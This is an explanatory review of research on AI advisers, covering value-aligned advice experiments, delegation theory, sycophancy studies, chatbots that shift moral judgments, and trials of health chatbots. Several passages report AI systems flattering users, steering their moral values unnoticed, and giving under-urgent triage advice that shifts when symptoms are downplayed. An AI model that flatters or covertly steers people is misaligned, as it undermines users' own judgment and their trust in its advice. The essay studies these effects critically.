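A simpler explanation doesn't require participants to care about reasons or want to hear a different view. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so they may have split the votes of everyone who liked it. Suppose participants agree with the option that the questionnaire assigned to them 60% of the time, and then pick at random between the two advisers recommending it. The other 40% of the time, they prefer the other option and choose the reason-aligned adviser, the only one that recommends it. The shares would then be 30%, 30% and 40%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

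The questionnaire could plausibly have been wrong that often. Miriam can value friendship above achievement and still decide to stay home, and then the "opposite" advice is what she wanted to hear. The researchers acknowledge that they measured alignment with people's values and not necessarily with their decisions. Some participants' explanations also fit this reading. Of the 31 who said their preferred adviser matched their own thinking, values or choices, 10 had picked the reason-aligned adviser.

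The sample makes the result even harder to interpret. Because 88% of participants put concern for others above self-advancement, the reason-aligned adviser usually recommended the self-advancing choice in the four dilemmas about those values and justified it by concern for others. Its advantage seemed larger in those dilemmas, which may simply be because people enjoy hearing that a self-advancing choice is good for others, for example that skipping a party is good for the friendship.

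The near tie between the fully aligned and decision-aligned advisers doesn't show that reasons are unimportant, either. People who checked the replies beforehand identified the recommended option 98% of the time, but when two replies recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3 out of 5 on average. A better test would ask participants for their own choice first and include the missing fourth adviser, which would tell Miriam to stay home for the sake of her career.

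### From asking to acting

Participants next considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Three were personal, such as apologising to a friend, and three affected other people, such as choosing which job candidates should advance. For each task, participants chose one adviser to consult and one to act for them, or refused all three advisers. They also chose whether to let an adviser draft replies to five friends who wanted advice. The advisers' shares in the table exclude refusals.

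| | Fully aligned | Decision-aligned | Reason-aligned | Refused all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about a dilemma | 31% | 29% | 40% | Not an option |
| Consulting, personal tasks | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| Consulting, tasks affecting others | 34% | 30% | 36% | 13% |
| Drafting replies to friends | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Acting, personal tasks | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Acting, tasks affecting others | 32% | 34% | 34% | 40% |

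Between the dilemmas and the new tasks, preference shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the reason-aligned adviser towards the fully aligned one. But the fully aligned adviser's 6-point lead in the new tasks wasn't statistically significant, so the firmer finding is that the reason-aligned adviser lost its advantage. The split vote could explain this too. Participants saw no replies to the new tasks, so no adviser could win by recommending what they already wanted to do.

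Refusals rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting. These rates are fairly comparable because both roles used the same six tasks. The medics who preferred aligned models to baseline ones had no option to refuse both.

People with more lopsided values were more likely to refuse a model's help. The third of participants with the most evenly balanced values refused in 5% of consulting choices and 16% of drafting choices, compared with 17% and 41% for the third with the most lopsided values. For acting, the relationship wasn't statistically significant. The people whose preferences are easiest to describe to a model may therefore be the least interested in its help.

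All the tasks were hypothetical, and no adviser sent or decided anything. Still, in a survey of 289 US adults in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), many respondents were similarly happy for AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email, its user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the email is any good. Someone may therefore refuse to delegate even to an agent that shares all their values, in which case closer alignment wouldn't change their mind.

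### When to delegate to an imperfect agent

People often delegate to others who don't fully share their values. An investor may use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser knows more about investing. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* examines when it is rational to delegate to an agent whose beliefs and values are uncertain to the person delegating. The answer depends on whether the person delegates every possible decision (universal delegation) or only some kinds (context-specific delegation).

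Universal delegation is very demanding. Even if the agent has exactly the person's values, the person must totally trust its beliefs:

E_person[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

X is any payoff, and t is any amount. The formula means that whenever the person learns that the agent expects a payoff of at least t, the person must expect at least t as well.

If the agent's values may differ from the person's, a further condition applies. Whenever the person would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. This condition is strict because a single exception breaks it. If the agent doesn't share one of these preferences, the person shouldn't let it choose between those two actions.

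Context-specific delegation can work with a much less trustworthy agent. In one of the paper's examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and must accept or decline a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The agent is badly underconfident, assigning rain a 60% probability whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. If the bet costs 50 cents, the agent accepts exactly when it will rain. At 90 cents it always declines and at 30 cents it always accepts, just as the person would. So the person never does worse by delegating these bets, even though the agent's probabilities are wrong.

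An agent may also have better options, which the paper calls greater reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice can come across three boxes, and Bob can come across those three plus two better ones. If every available box is equally likely, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.9. Alice should let Bob choose even if he keeps a fee of 1 each time. But greater reach can make delegation worse, since an agent may get into high-stakes negotiations that its user would never have entered.

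The theory assumes that the person and the agent both consistently maximise expected utility, which people and language models often fail to do. The paper therefore treats its results as a benchmark.

### A choice between two options

An example shows how much alignment an agent needs. Miriam chooses between two options and picks the one that is better by her own values 60% of the time. An agent identifies the option that is better by its own values 80% of the time. It ranks the two options as she does with probability s.

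If the agent shares her ranking, it picks her better option 80% of the time. If it has the opposite ranking, it does so only when it makes a mistake, which is 20% of the time. The probability that delegating succeeds is therefore:

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

This is greater than 0.6 when s is greater than two-thirds. An agent that shares her ranking 90% of the time succeeds 74% of the time, so she should use it. One that shares it half the time succeeds 50% of the time, so she should choose for herself.

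More generally, if Miriam succeeds with probability p and the agent finds its own favourite with probability q (where q is more than one-half), delegating pays when:

s > (p + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

If q is 0.7, the agent has to share her ranking more than 75% of the time. Competence can make up for only some misalignment, since even an agent that never made a mistake would have to share her ranking more than 60% of the time.

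The threshold also assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. If the stakes are twice as high in the choices where the agent's ranking differs from hers, s has to exceed 80%.

Which decisions she delegates also matters. Suppose the agent shares her ranking of restaurants 95% of the time but her ranking of family decisions only half the time, and she faces equally many of each. Delegating everything succeeds 63.5% of the time, slightly better than delegating nothing, while delegating only the restaurant choices succeeds 68.5% of the time.

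Miriam doesn't know s, and people seem to estimate it poorly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) let people delegate to an agent that followed their written instructions or to one that learned from their choices. Among people for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong.

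One safeguard is to limit what the agent can influence. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a clinic that uses an AI to decide whom to treat, without knowing whether the AI is trying to help or to cause harm. The clinic knows that 25% of patients need the treatment. If the clinic gives the AI only information that singles out 1% of patients, even a hostile AI can cause at most 1% to get treatment they don't need. But a helpful AI can then do little good. Miriam would make the same trade-off if she let an agent book restaurants but kept family decisions for herself.

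### What an adviser's score should reward

In Miriam's case, the usual alignment score would be higher for the wrong agent. An agent that always shared her ranking would choose well 80% of the time, but if its mistakes were unrelated to hers, it would match her actual choices only 56% of the time. An agent that copied her, mistakes included, would match them 100% of the time.

A useful adviser sometimes has to disagree with people, but they may ignore one that disagrees too often. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this trade-off. It assumes that people follow their own judgment when confident, and that when unsure, they follow the adviser at the same rate as it has agreed with them when they were confident.

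A less accurate adviser can help a person more if he listens to it more often. Suppose Tom is right in 60% of the cases where he is unsure. One adviser is right in 75% of those cases and always agrees with him when he is confident, so he always takes its advice when unsure and is also right in 75% of those cases. Another is right in 85% of them but agrees with him only half the time when he is confident, so he takes its advice in half of the unsure cases and is right in 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 60% = 72.5% of them.

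Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people when they are confident and one trained to correct them when they are unsure. In simulations based on data about people's accuracy and confidence, this raised the accuracy of their decisions by up to 9% compared with a standard model. But agreeing with a confident person to win their trust is close to flattery, and the analysis doesn't account for the possibility that agreement makes people more attached to their mistakes. The method also needs correct answers to train on, which everyday dilemmas don't have.

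Experimental evidence suggests that advice can broaden people's thinking even when it flatters them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before making a final choice. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. On tasks with correct answers, it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

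A more sycophantic version reduced the gap less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. This experiment gives better evidence than the three-adviser one that people can benefit from arguments they hadn't considered, because it asked people for their leanings instead of inferring them. However, the researchers couldn't measure whether people's choices improved on the subjective tasks. Participants were more confident that they had chosen well, but persuasion could also raise their confidence.

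### The case for matching people, and the risk of steering them

Many people want agreement when the problem is personal. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a topic with an agreeable AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, none of them labelled. Of the three, 54.6% of participants most wanted to continue with the agreeable AI, often because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. This fits the idea that participants in the three-adviser experiment often chose the advice they agreed with.

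The agreeable AI was popular, but that doesn't make it a good adviser. In a separate three-week study, people who used an agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). If people can like advice for the wrong reasons, developers can't use satisfaction ratings in place of a matching score.

A stronger argument for matching is that it limits the adviser's power. If developers reward a model for moving people away from their first choice, someone has to decide where it should move them. The reason-aligned adviser's replies also have the same form as moral reframing, a known persuasion technique that argues for a position from the audience's own values. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) describes research by Voelkel and Willer in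 which conservatives and moderates supported progressive economic policies more when the arguments appealed to patriotism, family or tradition. People rarely use the technique unprompted, even when offered money to be persuasive. GPT-5.5 wrote such arguments for every dilemma in the three-adviser experiment.

Chatbots can change people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from moral rules and the other from consequences. Afterwards, each group leaned more towards its chatbot's principles than the other group did, by 0.90 standard deviations for rules and 0.98 for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their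 answers, but they were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so this is good evidence that the chatbots had an effect.

People may not notice the influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. A chatbot then tried to raise their low ratings and lower their high ones. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes lasted two weeks. Participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as one that avoided moral discussion.

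Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out one possible explanation for part of this, which is that extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them. The ratings in the control conversations were steady, but this is weaker evidence against that explanation because they started near the middle and so had less room to drift.

Both experiments used chatbots that researchers had designed to push people in a particular direction, not ordinary advisers. But a developer could accidentally produce something similar by rewarding a model for changing people's minds. To test an adviser fairly, researchers would record what people intend to do before they see any advice, give some of them no adviser, and ask everyone weeks later whether they stand by their choice. Before asking, the researchers should also tell them what the developers had rewarded the adviser for,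 since people who were steered may feel differently about their choice once they know.

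## Health advice: benchmark scores against results with real users

Many health questions have a correct answer that doesn't depend on a person's values. For example, anyone with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck needs emergency care. This makes it easier to tell whether advice has helped than it is with everyday dilemmas, which have no correct answer to check against. Health advice is therefore a good place to test whether a model that scores well on its own also helps the people who use it, which is a more basic question than whether its advice fits their values.

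*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

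Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. For each, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to that choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service.

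The trial compares what a model can do alone with what people can do with it. It doesn't test the later step, whether advice fits a person's values, because the scenarios have right answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |

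The 47% for the control group is an estimate. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the people using models named one, about 47% of the control group did.

In a summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with language models. That is true for naming conditions, but the models made no clear difference to whether people chose the right level of care, which determines where someone goes for help. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

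The scoring may exaggerate the fall from 94.9%. An answer got credit if any condition it listed was correct, so a model that listed five conditions had five chances to be right, while participants listed 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer, because both groups were people answering the same question.

### Where the help was lost

To get help from a model, a person has to tell it enough for it to suggest the right condition, then pick that condition out from its other suggestions.

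The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues examined 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the person never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer.

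The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In another scenario, about bleeding around the brain, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important clue, but the other symptoms were alarming enough to justify emergency care, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

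The larger loss came after the model had made its suggestions. Since fewer than 34.5% of people named a relevant condition, at most about half of those who were offered one can have included it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. In *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article for general readers, the researchers explain that participants didn't always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis.

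Improving only the information that users give the model would therefore help less than one might hope. Suppose better questioning led a model to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and half of those users still named it in their answers. About 47% of all users would then name a relevant condition, roughly the same share as in the control group, which had no model.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as proxies

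Bean and colleagues also checked how well two cheaper tests predicted their results.

One benchmark was MedQA, which is made from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on those questions with how often people using that model named a relevant condition, and with how often those users chose the right level of care. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

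The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results. Small samples may explain some of this, since only six questions covered tinnitus, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 percentage points. But this noise doesn't explain why people did so much worse than expected from the exam scores.

The other proxy was simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, talked to each of the three models about each scenario ten times, and answered the same two questions as the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants' results.

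The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found similar uniformity among simulated customers.

Simulated patients could overstate success and still be useful if they predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. They didn't predict this at all for naming conditions, and Bean and colleagues call them only weakly predictive for choosing the level of care. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better.

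That comparison is a little harsh on the simulated patients. Their scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, so the relationship would look shallow even if they ranked the scenarios perfectly. If the reported margins of error are 95% confidence intervals, the correlations are about 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+, though ten scenarios are too few to estimate these precisely. Simulated patients may still be of some use for finding situations where people are likely to choose the wrong level of care, but they can't show how often that will happen.

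Making simulated patients more accurate won't necessarily make them more realistic. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tests an AI aid for choosing antidepressants with simulated patients, which conveyed their medical profiles with 96% to 99% accuracy. By contrast, many of the Oxford participants left out relevant details of the scenario in front of them.

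### Has the gap narrowed?

The models in the Oxford trial are long out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that current models answer health questions significantly better, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). That is very likely true, but the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could add only about five points on that measure. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from how models question people and present their suggestions.

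Doctors take a history to fill in what patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Models seem to be getting better at this kind of questioning. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical details one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an overall accuracy of 68.1%, and newer models tended to beat older ones. But the details came from written cases, not from people who might forget or misdescribe them.

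*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of chatbots' questions on people with real symptoms. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots, all based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information. On average, those four were 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

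This is good evidence that a model can recover much of what people leave out. However, Breda and colleagues counted a chatbot as accurate if its five most likely diagnoses included the one that the participant later reported from a health professional. They didn't score what users concluded from those five, which matters because the Oxford participants did poorly at choosing among a model's suggestions.

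Newer products can also make mistakes that users didn't cause. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians to test a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice often changed, usually to less urgent care, if a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

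None of these studies repeats the Oxford design with a current model, so they can't show whether the gap between how models perform alone and how people perform when using them has narrowed. A repeat should include a version of the model that interviews the person and ends with one clear recommendation, since that would address both points at which the Oxford participants failed to benefit from the model's help.

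### When a chatbot changes real care

Most research on symptom chatbots doesn't track users through to a clinic visit. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that the evidence on whether people use these chatbots or follow their advice mostly concerns what people intend to do.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It reports a trial of giving patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese public hospital. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share of visits with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, the effects for them were about 27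 and 16 points (4.6 and 2.7 divided by 0.17).

Both changes matched patterns in the chatbot's advice. It recommended tests without caution 94.5% of the time, but attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics. The researchers attribute this difference to developers' concern about legal liability. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

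Using fewer antibiotics may well be good medicine, and the researchers found no evidence of worse short-term health. But patients differ in how they weigh side effects against quicker relief, or the reassurance of a test against its cost, so an average shift towards testing doesn't show that each patient's care came closer to what they wanted.

### Advice about resuscitation

Values matter even more in decisions about resuscitation near the end of life. One patient with advanced cancer may want any chance of more time, while another may want to avoid dying on a ventilator.

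*Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared written advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini and DeepSeek in a trial with 189 such patients in an emergency department. The main outcome was the change in patients' scores on a questionnaire about their preferences for care. The trial tested non-inferiority, meaning that a model passed if the change in its group was unlikely to be more than 1.7 points lower than that in the clinician's group.

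Both models passed easily. The average change was 0.10 points lower for DeepSeek than for the clinician's group and 0.35 points higher for ChatGPT, and neither difference was statistically significant. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' advice also led to higher satisfaction, but the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

Non-inferiority is a sensible test for a painkiller because more pain relief is better for everyone, but no single shift in preferences about resuscitation is better for everyone. Suppose Miriam most wants to avoid aggressive treatment and Tom most wants to live longer. One adviser moves her 3 points towards refusing resuscitation and him 3 points towards accepting it. Another does the reverse. The average change is zero for both advisers, even though only the first helped Miriam and Tom towards choices that fit their goals.

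The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show how much patients' answers would have changed anyway. It supports the narrower conclusion that advice written by these models moved patients' average scores about as much as a clinician's advice did.

### Measuring whether a choice fits a patient's values

A more relevant outcome is value-choice agreement, the share of patients who choose the option that best fits their values. Researchers can measure it by asking patients to rate how much different outcomes matter to them, working out which option best fits those ratings, and checking whether the patients chose it.

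One method uses the logit rule. Suppose patients rate living longer (L) and staying comfortable (C) from 0 to 10. The predicted probability that a patient accepts resuscitation is:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bL − cC)))

Here b and c are the weights on the two ratings, and a is a general leaning towards accepting. Researchers estimate all three from patients' ratings and choices. If a is 0, b and c are both 0.5, and Tom rates living longer at 9 and comfort at 5, the formula gives him an 88% probability of accepting, so his choice agrees with his values if he accepts.

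The formula depends heavily on which patients researchers fit it to. If an adviser talks nearly everyone into refusing and researchers fit the formula to those same patients, the estimate of *a* will fall, and refusal will count as the choice that fits almost everyone's values. Fitting the formula to patients who received no advice avoids this problem.

A high rate of agreement can also be mostly due to chance. Suppose 85% of patients have values that favour refusing and 85% refuse. If values and choices were unrelated, they would still agree in 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of cases. An observed agreement of 80% would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.22.

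### When advice changes the values

Advice can change how patients rate their values as well as what they choose. Suppose half of a group of patients put living longer first and half put comfort first, and an adviser persuades all of them to put comfort first and refuse resuscitation. The choice matches the rated values of 100% of patients if researchers use ratings from after the advice, but only 50% if they use ratings from before it.

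The earlier ratings can be out of date for good reasons, even though they seem the safer standard. A patient who hears what life on a ventilator involves may discover that comfort matters more to them than they thought. A patient's choice can also change while their values stay the same, for example when they learn the real odds of surviving resuscitation.

Recording patients' values and factual beliefs separately, before and after the advice, would help show whether it informed or steered them. If a patient's estimate of survival becomes more accurate and their choice changes while their values stay the same, the advice has probably informed them. If their values move towards the adviser's position while their factual beliefs stay the same, the adviser is more likely to have steered them, though they may also have reconsidered for good reasons.

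Researchers could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving both the same facts, but with arguments that lean in opposite directions. If the groups make very different choices, and the choices in both groups closely match people's values as measured afterwards, that agreement mostly reflects the adviser's influence.

### Regret as a later check

Another approach is to ask patients later whether they regret the decision. In the Decision Regret Scale, a common questionnaire, patients rate how much they agree with five statements, such as that they would make the same choice again. Researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. A patient who is one step away from the least regretful answer on every statement scores 25.

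Regret depends partly on luck. If a treatment goes badly for 20% of patients and half of those patients regret it, 10% of all patients will express regret even if everyone chose in line with their values. Patients can also come to accept a choice that an adviser steered them into, so low regret doesn't prove that the choice was theirs. Only patients who survive can report regret, and tests of predictors for incapacitated patients have the same limitation.

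Patients often make decisions about resuscitation before they need it. Researchers could therefore ask them a few days after the advice whether they still agree with their decision, before the outcome can influence their answer. Patients who had changed their minds could still change their instructions.
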